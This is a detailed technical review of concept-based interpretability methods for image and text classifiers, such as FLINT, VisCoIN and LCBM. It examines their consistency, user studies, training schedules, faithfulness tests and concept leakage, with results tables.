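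A more basic problem is that exaggerating a concept shows what the translator has learned to draw for a given activation, which may differ from what activates the concept. Suppose that a concept responds only to red eyes, and nearly all the red-eyed birds in the training set are black. The translator could reduce its reconstruction error by drawing darker feathers whenever the concept is active. A user would then see both features change and conclude that the concept responds to both. One could check by changing the eyes and the feathers separately, feeding each altered picture back into the classifier, and measuring the concept's activation.

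Activation maximisation does not have this problem, because it works directly on the concept function. *ProDG* (2026) combines it with a frozen generator to explain a trained classifier without any real images. The generator is guided by numerical inputs called text embeddings. *ProDG* searches for embeddings whose images strongly activate one concept and keep it separate from the others.

### Measuring consistency

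Parekh and colleagues also tested whether raising a concept's activation changes different images in the same way. For each concept, they took 100 images that activated it strongly and generated two versions of each, one with the activation set to zero and one with it set to twice the highest value among the 100. They then trained a linear classifier on ResNet50's intermediate features to tell the two versions apart, and tested it on pairs made from new images. The concept's consistency is this classifier's accuracy, which would be 50% if it were guessing.

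| Dataset | FLAEM | FLINT | VisCoIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 57.0% | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 55.6% | 72.6% | 85.0% |
| Cars | 54.9% | 70.0% | 82.7% |

VisCoIN's results also varied less from concept to concept. On the bird dataset, the standard deviation across concepts was 8.4 points, compared with 18 for FLINT. Setting the activation to three times the maximum raised VisCoIN's average on that dataset to 93.4% and FLINT's to 76.4%.

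A high score shows that a concept has a repeatable effect, but not that it changes only one feature. A concept that made every face both squint and grow a beard would also score high. A version of VisCoIN built on another generator, ProgressiveGAN, seems to have had this problem. It averaged 93.8% on faces, but the concept its designers chose to illustrate changed both the smile and the hair length.

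The comparison also disadvantages FLINT because it uses images from FLINT's decoder, whereas FLINT normally explains its concepts through activation maximisation. If the decoder blurs a beak, a change to the beak is hard to see, however well the concept identifies beaks. On small greyscale images of clothing, which a simple decoder can reproduce well, FLINT scored 96.2% and a version of VisCoIN scored 94.3%. VisCoIN's advantage on birds and cars therefore probably comes largely from better image quality.

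A second test used the bird dataset's 312 human-labelled attributes, such as wing colour. Parekh and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the probability of each attribute, and recorded which estimates rose by more than 0.1 when they raised a concept from zero to three times its maximum. For each concept, they found the attribute that rose in the largest share of images. This share averaged 64.4% for VisCoIN and 39.6% for FLINT. Choosing the best of 312 attributes inflates both figures, and other attributes may have risen as well. But unlike the consistency score, this test connects the changes to features that people have named.

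### LCBM's user study

De Santis and colleagues compared LCBM's concepts with BotCL's in a study of 72 people. Each person answered 18 questions, half about each system, and the questions were of three kinds:

- **Finding the intruder:** five images appeared together, four of them from the same concept, and the participant had to pick out the fifth.
- **Completing the set:** the participant saw four images from one concept and chose another that belonged with them. The wrong options came from other concepts in the same model.
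- **Naming:** the participant described a set of images in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern".

Answering "none" counted as a mistake in the first two tasks. For naming, the researchers used a language model to turn the answers into vectors and measured how similar the vectors were.

People did better with LCBM's concepts than with BotCL's in all three tasks. The largest gains were 25% in accuracy for finding the intruder, 64% in accuracy for completing the set, and 0.35 in the similarity of the names. Each participant answered nine questions about LCBM across the three tasks, so they saw only a small part of the model. BotCL may also have been a weak baseline, as in the accuracy comparison.

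Naming a concept is a harder test than FLINT's survey because participants get no description. But the score measures whether people agree, and they could all agree on a wrong name. If a concept's top images all show corals on a blue background, most people will write "coral" even if the concept responds to the blue.

People can also find an intruder without knowing what the concept is. De Santis and colleagues give an example in which the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. A participant who noticed either difference would answer correctly, though the concept might depend on only one of them, or on neither.

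### Names written by a language model

Looking through hundreds of concepts by hand takes time, and a language model can do some of the work. De Santis and colleagues suggest using a vision-language model to label LCBM's concepts, though they expect it to work less well in fields that its training barely covered.

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECO-Concept, a system that classifies text using 20 learned concepts and tests the summary generated for each one. GPT-4o reads the ten passages that activate a concept most and summarises what they share. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then uses only that summary to mark where the concept should occur in other passages. If its marks differ from the actual activations, a penalty in the training loss pushes the concept to fit the summary better. After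 this training, 15% to 40% of the concepts still had no clear meaning, depending on the dataset.

This is a stricter test than judging whether a name suits the top examples, because people or models must be able to use the name to predict the concept's activation in text that the first model did not see. For FLINT, one could give people the words "long sleeves" and new pictures, and ask them to estimate how strongly each picture activates concept 24. The survey did not include this task.

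### From recognising concepts to predicting the model

The studies of FLINT and LCBM show that people can often recognise what a concept's example images have in common, but neither asked them to predict what the model would do. A person might name every concept correctly and still not know which class the model will choose when an image contains both long sleeves and a hood.

Simulatability is how well people can predict a model's output. Sun and colleagues measured it for ECO-Concept and three other concept methods on beer reviews and news articles. They also gave people an intruder task with four texts. In the table, "prediction" is the share of the model's outputs that people guessed correctly.

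| Method | Beer: intruder | Beer: prediction | News: intruder | News: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | 80.8% | – | 70.8% |
| Concept-Shap | 48.3% | 83.3% | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 50.0% | 95.0% | 75.0% | 78.3% |
| Cockatiel | 63.3% | 96.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 75.0% | 98.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% |

Methods with more recognisable concepts tended to help people more with prediction, but the sizes of the differences don't match, so an intruder score is a poor substitute for a prediction test. On beer reviews, Concept-Shap and ProtoTEx scored almost the same in the intruder task but nearly 12 points apart in prediction. On news, ProtoTEx's concepts were easier to recognise than Concept-Shap's, but people predicted equally well with both.

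Even these prediction scores may be too high, because people saw an explanation of the output they were guessing. An explanation that highlights "wonderful aroma" in a beer review, for example, reveals the answer. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter three-phase procedure. Participants first learn about the task and the model's main concepts, then study examples with the model's predictions and explanations, and finally predict the model's output for new inputs without explanations. Poché and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had applied simulatability to concept-based explanations.

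Poché and colleagues ran this test with language models in place of people, on text classifiers whose concepts came from post-hoc methods. When the classes had their real names, explanations made no detectable difference, apparently because the language model solved the task without using them. When placeholders such as "Class_0" replaced names such as "Surgeon", explanations clearly helped. They stress that nobody has shown that people would rank the explanation methods in the same order.

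People could take the same shortcut with FLINT. Its QuickDraw predictor classifies 85.7% of sketches correctly, so someone who identified every sketch correctly would predict that share of its outputs without knowing any of its concepts. A useful test would have to concentrate on the sketches the predictor gets wrong.

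## Training all the parts at once

FLINT has four sets of weights to learn: those of the predictor, the concept network $\Psi$, the output matrix $W$ and the decoder. Parekh and colleagues adjust all of them to lower a single total,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{of}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{if}} + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cd}}.$$

The first term is the predictor's cross-entropy on the true labels. The others are the output-fidelity loss, the reconstruction loss, and a combined conciseness and diversity loss. This combined loss has weight $\delta$ and includes the $\ell_1$ penalty with its own weight $\eta$, so the penalty's weight in the total is $\delta\eta$.

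### Where the terms meet

No term reaches every part of the system. The table shows which weights each one can change.

| Term | Predictor, up to the last layer read | Predictor, later layers | Concept network | Output matrix | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Output fidelity | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reconstruction | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
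| Conciseness and diversity | yes | no | yes | no | no |

The true labels appear only in the prediction term, so the interpreter learns about the classes indirectly, from the predictor's output and the hidden layers they share. On CIFAR-10, the predictor and interpreter share the first seven of ResNet18's eight blocks, and all four terms train these blocks. The last block and the final linear layer learn only from the labels and the interpreter's output.

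Training the concept network means balancing reconstruction, sparsity and agreement with the predictor. Suppose many training pictures show trucks against a dark sky. A concept for the dark sky improves the reconstruction but adds to the sparsity penalty, and it may not improve agreement with the predictor. A concept that copies the truck score improves agreement with little added sparsity penalty, but gives the decoder little information about the picture.

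The optimiser, Adam, limits the effect of the loss weights. It divides each step by the typical recent size of the gradient, so if only one loss term contributes to a parameter's gradient, multiplying that term by a constant hardly changes the steps. Raising $\gamma$ therefore has almost no direct effect on the decoder, and raising $\beta$ has almost none on $W$. The loss weights matter in the concept network and the predictor, where terms compete.

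### Choosing the weights

| | MNIST, FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | QuickDraw | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output fidelity, $\beta$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Reconstruction, $\gamma$ | 0.8 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Conciseness and diversity, $\delta$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $\ell_1$ penalty within it, $\eta$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Passes through the training data | 12 | 25 | 12 | 50 |

Parekh and colleagues raised $\gamma$ until the reconstruction error halved, and chose $\beta$ to get high agreement without concepts exclusive to one class. They set $\delta$ and $\eta$ mostly by rule of thumb and found that small changes to either made little difference. The weights chosen for CIFAR-10 also worked for CIFAR-100, which suggests that the settings carry over between similar datasets. None of these rules measures whether a person can understand the concepts.

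With the same design, the balance between the losses can differ greatly from one dataset to another. At the end of training on MNIST, the output-fidelity loss is 0.16 and the reconstruction loss is 0.029, which add 0.08 and 0.023 to the total after weighting. On QuickDraw, the weighted contributions are 0.034 and 0.345. Reconstruction therefore contributes ten times as much as output fidelity on QuickDraw, but less than a third as much on MNIST. The size of a loss is only a rough guide to its influence on the network's parameters, but a difference this large probably affects what the concepts encode.

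### Bringing the terms in by stages

Introducing every term at once often made training go very badly, so Parekh and colleagues introduce them on a schedule measured in epochs, or passes through the training data.

1. For the first two epochs, train with the prediction and reconstruction terms only.
2. In the third epoch, add output fidelity.
3. From the fourth epoch to the last, add conciseness and diversity as well.

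They do not explain the order, but it makes sense. $W$ does not change during the first two epochs, so the interpreter's output is still arbitrary. Since output fidelity also pulls the predictor towards the interpreter, using it from the start would mix that arbitrary output into the predictor's target. Early sparsity is risky because once a concept's activation is zero for every image, its gradient may vanish too, and the concept may never recover.

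An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested how much the timing matters by varying the epoch at which the output fidelity term was added. The conciseness and diversity terms were always added one epoch later.

| Output fidelity enters at epoch | Predictor accuracy | Fidelity | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.6% | 93.5% | 0.421 |
| 6 | 85.0% | 93.1% | 0.426 |
| 10 | 84.6% | 93.9% | 0.422 |
| 14 | 84.2% | 92.1% | 0.445 |
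| 21 | 84.6% | 91.2% | 0.450 |
| 24 | 84.4% | 86.3% | 0.524 |

Starting the delayed terms at any epoch up to 10 works about equally well. The run that started them at epoch 24 of 25 still reached 86.3% agreement, after only two epochs of training for it. That run has the highest reconstruction error in the table even though the reconstruction term was active throughout, probably because the delayed terms changed the activations and left the decoder almost no time to adjust.

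The experiment supports starting early, but no run used all the terms from the first epoch, so it doesn't test the schedule's original purpose. I trust the designers' claim that using all the terms from the start fails, because they had good reason to prefer a simpler procedure, but they give no figures for how often it fails or how badly.

### What it costs

On CIFAR-10 and QuickDraw, FLINT took about 10% longer to train than the predictor alone, because the added networks are shallow compared with ResNet18. On MNIST, the predictor is also shallow, and joint training took about twice as long.

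SENN was much slower to train. Parekh and colleagues trained both systems for the same number of epochs on the same kind of graphics processor and averaged the times over four runs.

| Dataset | FLINT (seconds) | SENN (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 518 | 2,311 | 4.5 |
| FashionMNIST | 519 | 2,333 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,548 | 10,210 | 6.6 |
| QuickDraw | 1,207 | 10,548 | 8.7 |

The main cause is SENN's stability penalty, which contains the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. Ordinary training runs the network forwards to get the loss, then backwards to get the gradient for each weight. SENN needs a backward pass just to compute its loss, and then has to differentiate through that pass too. The two systems also used different network designs on CIFAR-10 and QuickDraw, so the penalty may not explain the whole ratio on those datasets.

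The penalty also needs the Jacobian, which has one entry for each pair of concept and pixel value. That is about 110,000 entries for 36 concepts and a CIFAR-10 picture, and about 50 million for 256 concepts and a 256-by-256-pixel colour photograph. The VisCoIN experiments left SENN out because of the computation this requires.

FLAEM avoids the problem by dropping the network that computes SENN's changing weights. Sarkar and colleagues estimate that FLAEM needs about 60% of SENN's storage and training time, but about 1.5 times what a concept bottleneck model needs, because of the decoder. The decoder is needed only during training, so making predictions and extracting concepts take about as long as in a bottleneck model.

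These figures exclude tuning. When the predictor and interpreter train together, each new choice of $\beta$ or $\gamma$ requires retraining the predictor. With a frozen predictor, a designer can try many interpreters on the same network. Joint training probably takes less computation for a single run from scratch, while post-hoc fitting takes less when the predictor already exists or when $\beta$ and $\gamma$ need a long search.

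### What joint training buys

Few people would use the method if training with an interpreter made the predictor much worse. Parekh and colleagues compared jointly trained predictors with identical networks trained on the labels alone. They also froze the label-only networks, then fitted FLINT's interpreter to them. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Dataset | Accuracy, trained alone | Accuracy, trained jointly | Fidelity, joint | Fidelity, frozen predictor |
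|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.4 | 90.5 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 93.2 | 89.1 |
| QuickDraw | 85.3 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.7 | 70.8 | 85.2 | – |
| CUB-200 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 80.0 | – |

The predictor's accuracy changes by at most 0.4 points in either direction. Accuracy drops mainly when someone uses the interpreter's answer instead of the predictor's. On FashionMNIST, the interpreter is 86.8% accurate, 3.6 points below the ordinary network. It is still more accurate than SENN on FashionMNIST (84.2%) and CIFAR-10 (84.0% against 77.8%), and the two are nearly equal on MNIST and QuickDraw.

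Joint training does less well in the fidelity columns. It is meant to shape the hidden layers so that a few concepts can describe them, but on MNIST and QuickDraw the interpreter agrees with a frozen predictor just as often as with a jointly trained one. On FashionMNIST it agrees more often with the frozen predictor, perhaps because a fixed target is easier to match than one that is still changing.

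CIFAR-10 is the exception, where joint training leads by 4.1 points. But the frozen version used half the fidelity weight, to avoid class-exclusive concepts, and a lower weight could reduce agreement by itself. Joint training at the same weight, 0.3, would help show whether the lead comes from joint training or from the higher weight, but no such run is reported. The frozen version's need for a lower weight may itself point to a benefit of joint training, in which the reconstruction term also acts on the shared layers and may keep enough detail in them to make copying the class scores less likely.

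In the timing experiment, the predictor trained for 20 epochs without any pressure to agree with an interpreter before output fidelity was added at epoch 21. After five more epochs, agreement reached 91.2%, compared with 89.1% for the frozen network. So the advantage on CIFAR-10 doesn't require training the predictor for agreement from early on. The higher $\beta$, the reconstruction term or a quick late adjustment of the predictor could each explain it.

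If joint training made a predictor simpler in general, the predictor should also be easier for VIBI, the black-box explainer from the earlier comparison, to imitate. VIBI's agreement was higher for the jointly trained predictors by 0.8 points on MNIST, 1.3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on QuickDraw, and unchanged on FashionMNIST. Joint training therefore does very little to help an outside method imitate the predictor.

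The audio experiments described earlier support joint training more strongly, because the by-design interpreter classified the ESC-50 recordings more accurately than the post-hoc one, although higher accuracy is not evidence that the concepts became clearer.

FLINT's survey covered only jointly trained concepts, and nobody has asked people to compare them with concepts fitted to a frozen network. This is the most important gap in the evidence. Accuracy, agreement and the number of relevant concepts are about the same with both methods, so clearer concepts would be the main remaining reason to train everything together.

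Judging by bottleneck models trained with human labels, the effect could go the other way. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares three ways of training them. Independent training fits the concept predictor and the classifier separately, using the true concept labels for both. Sequential training fits the concept predictor, freezes it, and trains the classifier on its outputs. Joint training fits both together and often gives the best accuracy, but the concepts can drift from their intended meanings as they pick up extra information about the class. FLINT's concepts have no intended meanings, so nobody could measure the same drift if it happened there.

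### Freezing the backbone

Most later systems train the added parts together and leave the backbone, the network whose hidden layers they take as input, unchanged. Parekh and colleagues did this for sound in 2022. VisCoIN does it for photographs, with both the classifier and the image generator frozen. Gradients pass back through the frozen generator to train the translator and the concept network.

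Parekh and colleagues use a pretrained generator in VisCoIN because it reduces the computation needed for training, makes training less complex and can be reused. They contrast this with Garg and colleagues' variant of FLAEM, which trains a generator and discriminator along with everything else, even though GANs are hard to train on their own. Some of the work VisCoIN avoids during joint training still has to be done beforehand, by whoever trains the generator. A public generator was available for faces, but the generators for birds and cars had to be adapted from related models, which took 21 and 18.5 hours respectively on one graphics processor.

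A frozen classifier can also supply targets for images that have no labels. Each VisCoIN training batch contains eight real photographs and eight generated images, and the interpreter learns to match the classifier's output on all sixteen. On CUB-200, replacing this target with the true labels lowered the interpreter's accuracy from 79.44% to 78.89% and made the reconstructions a little less like the originals.

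The table compares the accuracy of the concept-based models with that of the frozen ResNet50 classifier on which VisCoIN is built.

| Dataset | Classes | Black box | VisCoIN | FLINT | FLAEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, young or old | 2 | 87.71% | 87.71% | 87.25% | 88.18% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 200 | 80.56% | 79.44% | 77.2% | 51.76% |
| Cars | 196 | 82.28% | 79.89% | 75.95% | 50.02% |

VisCoIN loses no accuracy on faces, 1.1 points on birds and 2.4 on cars. These small losses are worth accepting for a prediction that is an exact weighted sum of concepts, although the sum can be long, with up to 256 concepts.

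VisCoIN and FLINT both used a frozen classifier, so their results in the table don't show whether freezing works better than joint training. Parekh and colleagues also gave both methods the same pretrained ResNet50, hidden layers and number of concepts, so VisCoIN's lead must come from its other losses, its generator or its tuning. They chose VisCoIN's weights through experiments on these datasets, but for FLINT they mostly kept the settings from its earlier bird experiment, which used a smaller network and joint training.

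FLAEM's figures in the VisCoIN comparison need even more caution. Sarkar and colleagues had reported 61.49% accuracy from concepts on birds, almost ten points higher, with the smaller ResNet18 and an older version of the dataset with about half as many images. In the comparison, FLAEM mostly ran with its default settings on a different, larger network, so its poor score may reflect that set-up as much as the method.

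A clearer benefit of freezing is that designers can use a stronger backbone. FLINT's jointly trained ResNet18 predictor reached 71.0% accuracy on CUB-200, and even the FLINT interpreter on a frozen ResNet50 reached 77.2%. Parekh and colleagues also tried VisCoIN with a vision transformer, fine-tuning only the transformer's final classification layer on CUB-200. The transformer reached 86.66% and the interpreter 85.86%. The reconstructions resembled the originals less than with ResNet50, so better features for classification did not make the concepts easier to visualize.

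The losses still conflict in the concept network when the backbone is frozen. Raising VisCoIN's output-fidelity weight from 0.1 to 0.5 increased accuracy on birds from 76.9% to 79.44% with no change in perceptual distance. Raising it further to 2 added only 0.2 points of accuracy and worsened the distance from 0.545 to 0.586.

Freezing the backbone also means that training can't repair its hidden layers. If the backbone has discarded the shape of a beak, no concept network can recover it. De Santis and colleagues train LCBM's concept networks, prototypes, classifier and decoder together on a frozen backbone, but they trained the black-box baseline end to end, so it could adapt all its features to the task. This may be why LCBM fell well behind the baseline on CUB-200 with ResNet18 but almost matched it with a vision transformer, whose features probably already contained most of what the task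 requires.

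## Testing whether the concepts explain the prediction

Two models can choose the same class using different features. Suppose a predictor recognises ships by the water around them, while its interpreter relies on a concept for hulls. Most photographs of ships show both, so the two models would agree on nearly every test picture, and every explanation would cite the hull. Given a photograph of a ship in dry dock, the predictor might choose another class while the interpreter still chose "ship". Output fidelity measures only agreement, so a high score doesn't establish faithfulness, which requires the prediction to depend on the concepts that the explanation names.

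### Where the predictor and interpreter separate

FLINT's shared hidden layers keep its two models close, but they don't rule out this problem. After the last shared layer, the two models process the same information separately, and either can use a feature that the other doesn't.

This seems to have happened on QuickDraw. Parekh and colleagues show 26 examples of odd sketches of cats that the predictor classified correctly, although "cat" was not among the interpreter's top three classes. They concluded that the predictor had learned to recognise such drawings in a way the interpreter could not explain at all. The shared layers must have contained the evidence the predictor used, but the interpreter either did not extract it or gave it too little weight.

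Parekh and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to define faithfulness when the predictor and interpreter are different models. Their main reply is that one can deploy the interpreter $g$ and discard the end of the predictor.

In the published results, $g$ is at most 0.6 points less accurate than the predictor on CIFAR-10, QuickDraw and MNIST. On FashionMNIST, accuracy falls from 90.5% to 86.8%, so $g$ makes almost 40% more mistakes. The reply is therefore convincing on three of the four datasets, but anyone who keeps the FashionMNIST predictor for its accuracy still has the original problem.

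Deploying $g$ also explains only the last step of the computation, because most of ResNet18 still lies between the picture and the concepts. If the explanation for "truck" is a high activation of the wheel concept, the sum is correct, but the concept may have responded to the road under the wheels.

### Shuffling the activations

A simple way to test whether a model's predictions depend on its concepts is to scramble the concept activations. For each test image, Parekh and colleagues shuffled the activations among the concepts, so the value for wheels might replace the value for white fur, and then computed the class as usual. They reported the drop in accuracy for FLINT's interpreter and for SENN. The figures in the table are the original accuracies minus these drops.

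| Dataset | FLINT's interpreter, before | After shuffling | SENN, before | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.3% | 10.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 86.8% | 10.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.0% | 9.6% | 77.8% | 60.3% |
| QuickDraw | 85.4% | 10.5% | 85.5% | 85.2% |

All four datasets have ten classes, so FLINT's interpreter does no better than guessing after the shuffle. SENN loses only 0.3 to 17.5 points.

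SENN's prediction can stay the same after its concept activations are shuffled because its weights also depend on the image. Suppose two concepts have activations of 0.9 and 0.2, and the weights computed for this image are 3 and 2 for the correct class and −1 and −2 for a wrong one. The correct class scores 3.1 and the wrong one −1.3. Swapping the activations changes the scores to 2.4 and −2.0, but the prediction stays the same because both concepts have higher weights for the correct class. On MNIST and QuickDraw, SENN's predictions must come almost entirely from its weights, which is consistent with the earlier attack that changed its concepts but left its weights and labels nearly unchanged. A reader would therefore learn little about why SENN chose a digit from a list of its most active concepts.

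FLINT's result is less impressive than it looks. Its output matrix is fixed, so the activations are the only information about the image that reaches the interpreter's output, and scrambling them was almost bound to ruin the prediction. Class-exclusive concepts would do just as well on this test. The test also provides no evidence about the predictor $f$, which doesn't use the concept activations.

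### Removing the relevant concepts

A more selective test removes only the concepts that the explanation calls important. Doing this inside a linear output layer would prove nothing, because the class score falls by exactly the contributions removed. For VisCoIN, Parekh and colleagues therefore made the change in the picture:

1. Generate a reconstruction from all the concept activations and record the probability that the interpreter gives to the originally predicted class.
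2. Set every concept with a relevance above a threshold to zero and generate a second picture.
3. Run the interpreter on the second picture and record how far the probability has fallen.

The table gives the median fall over 1,000 test images at a threshold of 0.1. The random baseline removes the same number of concepts as VisCoIN's test, chosen at random.

| Dataset | Random | FLINT | FLAEM | VisCoIN |
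|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, young or old | 0.030 | 0.254 | 0.091 | 0.267 |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 0.034 | 0.004 | below 0.001 | 0.251 |
| Cars | 0.035 | 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.161 |

Removing the concepts that VisCoIN scores as relevant lowers the probability more than removing randomly chosen ones, about seven times as much on birds. This is good evidence that the relevance scores identify information the interpreter uses, although the scores also depend on the arbitrary shifts in the output weights described earlier.

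The comparison with FLINT is much weaker evidence, because the test depends on the decoder. Removing concepts might lower the probability of the right bird by 0.25, from 0.90 to 0.65, but if a blurred reconstruction starts at 0.02, the probability can't fall by more than 0.02, even if the removed concepts were the only ones that mattered. FLINT's decoder learned only to match pixels, while VisCoIN's reclassification term rewards pictures that keep their original class. Parekh and colleagues found that giving this term more weight improved the removal test results.

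The results for faces support this interpretation. With only two classes, the probability can start near 0.5 even for a poor reconstruction, so it has room to fall. On faces, FLINT does almost as well as VisCoIN at a threshold of 0.1, and better at 0.2 (0.201 against 0.171). FLINT's score of 0.004 on birds may therefore reflect its poor reconstructions more than its concepts. Reporting each fall as a share of the starting probability would make the comparison fairer, as would training the same kind of generator for both systems.

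The test also runs the interpreter on the altered pictures. This is the right choice for VisCoIN because its interpreter makes the final prediction. For FLINT as originally designed, it would also be useful to know whether the predictor's probability falls.

### Switching LCBM's concepts on and off

In a bottleneck model with human labels, an expert can correct a wrong concept and see whether the prediction improves. Nobody knows the correct values of learned concepts, so De Santis and colleagues instead tested LCBM by flipping each concept's on-off score with a certain probability and measuring how much accuracy fell as they raised that probability. They switched a concept off by setting its score to 0, and on by setting its score to 1 and replacing its embedding with the concept's prototype, which is the same for every image.

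LCBM's accuracy fell about as much as that of the comparison models, and its losses on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet were among the largest. De Santis and colleagues consider this notable because such changes usually have little effect on supervised models with embeddings unless those models have had special training. They describe the even-or-odd digit task as an exception because LCBM's accuracy there fell only to 50%, but guessing between two classes also achieves 50%. A model with accuracy below that is still using the concepts but getting the answer backwards.

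These results show that LCBM needs its concept layer, but they don't separate the effect of the scores from that of the embeddings, because setting a score to 0 also blocks the embedding. Debot and Marra's test for side channels could separate the two by keeping every score unchanged and replacing only the embeddings of the active concepts with their prototypes. If accuracy collapsed, the prediction would depend mainly on information that the explanation doesn't show.

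### Leakage

The same problem can occur without embeddings. Leakage means that a concept's activation carries information about the class beyond what the concept appears to represent. Suppose a model has to distinguish pullovers from coats, and every photograph shows a long-sleeved garment against a plain background. The sleeve concept has a weight of 10 for "pullover" and 0 for "coat", and the background concept has a weight of 0 for "pullover" and 8 for "coat".

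| | Photograph of a pullover | Photograph of a coat |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of "long sleeves" | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Activation of "plain background" | 1 | 1 |
| Score for "pullover" | 9 | 7 |
| Score for "coat" | 8 | 8 |

The model classifies both garments correctly. Its explanation for the pullover is "long sleeves", although the coat has long sleeves too. The model separates them by the difference between activations of 0.9 and 0.7, which has nothing to do with whether sleeves are present. Rounding the activations to 0 or 1 would give both garments a score of 10 for "pullover" and 8 for "coat", so the model would get every coat wrong.

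Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration of leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using meaningless concepts. They generated random yes-or-no concept labels by dividing the data with random planes, then trained one model to predict these labels and a second to predict the class from the first model's outputs. As they added more random concepts, the second model came close to the accuracy possible with the original features. It was always more accurate with "soft" outputs, which can take intermediate values, than with "hard" outputs rounded to yes or no, but the hard outputs also carried more information than intended. The first model was trained without the class labels, so leakage does not require joint training.

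Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, report that this work found hard concepts leak more, but the experiment with random concepts contradicts that claim.

Leakage matters when someone relies on a concept's name. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the listed concepts do not cover. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in the activation for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change that hidden information.

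The same paper measures leakage by comparing how much the predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ and the true concept $c_i$ reveal about the class $y$:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $H(y)$ is the initial uncertainty about the class. In the clothing example with equal numbers of pullovers and coats, the true presence of long sleeves gives no information about the class, while the activation determines it completely, so the score is 1, the maximum. A related score, ICL, measures how much more information the predicted concepts provide about one another than the true concepts do.

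Leakage may not show up in ordinary accuracy. One experiment compared two models on images of simple 3D shapes, one trained with ten times as much weight on the concept labels as the other. Both had perfect concept and class accuracy to three decimal places. The researchers then gave each model's output layer the true concept values. The model with more concept supervision was as accurate as an output layer trained on the true values, while the other was 67 points less accurate. Its output layer had learned to use information in the activations that the true concept values lacked. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

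Several other papers have proposed measures:

- *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one linear classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, and measures how much better the second predicts the class. Its illustration is a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to predict "male".
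- Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the extra information directly. In their tests, mostly on synthetic data, the stability of the estimate depended on which classifier they used to make it.
- *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL for four architectures, each trained once. The scores were 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, 0.108 for a probabilistic version and 0.002 for a model called ECBM.

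A model can have low leakage even if its concepts don't explain its prediction. ECBM's leakage score is close to zero because ECBM predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts carry little extra information about the class. FLINT's predictor bypasses its concepts in the same way.

All these measures were designed for supervised concepts, because they compare each activation with a true value, which FLINT's concepts lack. Leakage is still a concern, since it generally grew as models received less concept supervision, and FLINT receives none. For a learned concept, the relevant gap is between its activation and the name people give it. One could measure this gap by asking people to mark which test pictures show long sleeves, treating their answers as the true values of concept 24, and computing CTL. An easier check is to round FLINT's activations to on or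 off, retrain the output layer, and see how much accuracy falls. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such rounding as an improvised way to limit the information passing through a concept. Rounding would also remove legitimate differences of degree, so the fall in accuracy would be only an upper limit on the harm from leakage.

Even a concept with a human label may respond to the wrong part of the picture. Sinha and Zhang describe one study in which the evidence for a concept included background noise, and another in which models still gave values for a concept after researchers had covered the part of the image that showed it. Both studies concerned supervised models, but the second test would be easy to run on FLINT, for example by covering the wheels of a truck and checking whether the wheel concept stays active.

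### Different domains and different training runs

If "long sleeves" is part of what makes something a pullover, the concept should be active for most pullovers. Sinha and Zhang call this property concept fidelity: examples of the same class should share most of their concepts. They cite earlier work, led by Sinha, which found that unsupervised methods often used completely different concepts for examples of one class, even when their accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks. The problem was worse across domains, which are different kinds of data for the same task, such as photographs and drawings of the same objects. The proposed remedy ties each concept to learned example images during training. These findings come from the remedy's developers. FLINT's experiments never test one trained model on a second domain.

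Learned concepts can also pick up accidental features of one dataset. In another study that Sinha and Zhang describe, a version of SENN trained on dashboard-camera images learned mostly background features and ignored traffic lights. Such concepts may explain the model's predictions accurately on the roads where it was trained, but they are likely to change or stop being useful elsewhere.

It is also unclear whether training the same system twice produces the same concepts. Parekh and colleagues trained FLINT four times on each main dataset, and its accuracy and agreement varied little between runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.4 points. They didn't compare the concepts, and similar accuracy is only weak evidence of similar concepts.

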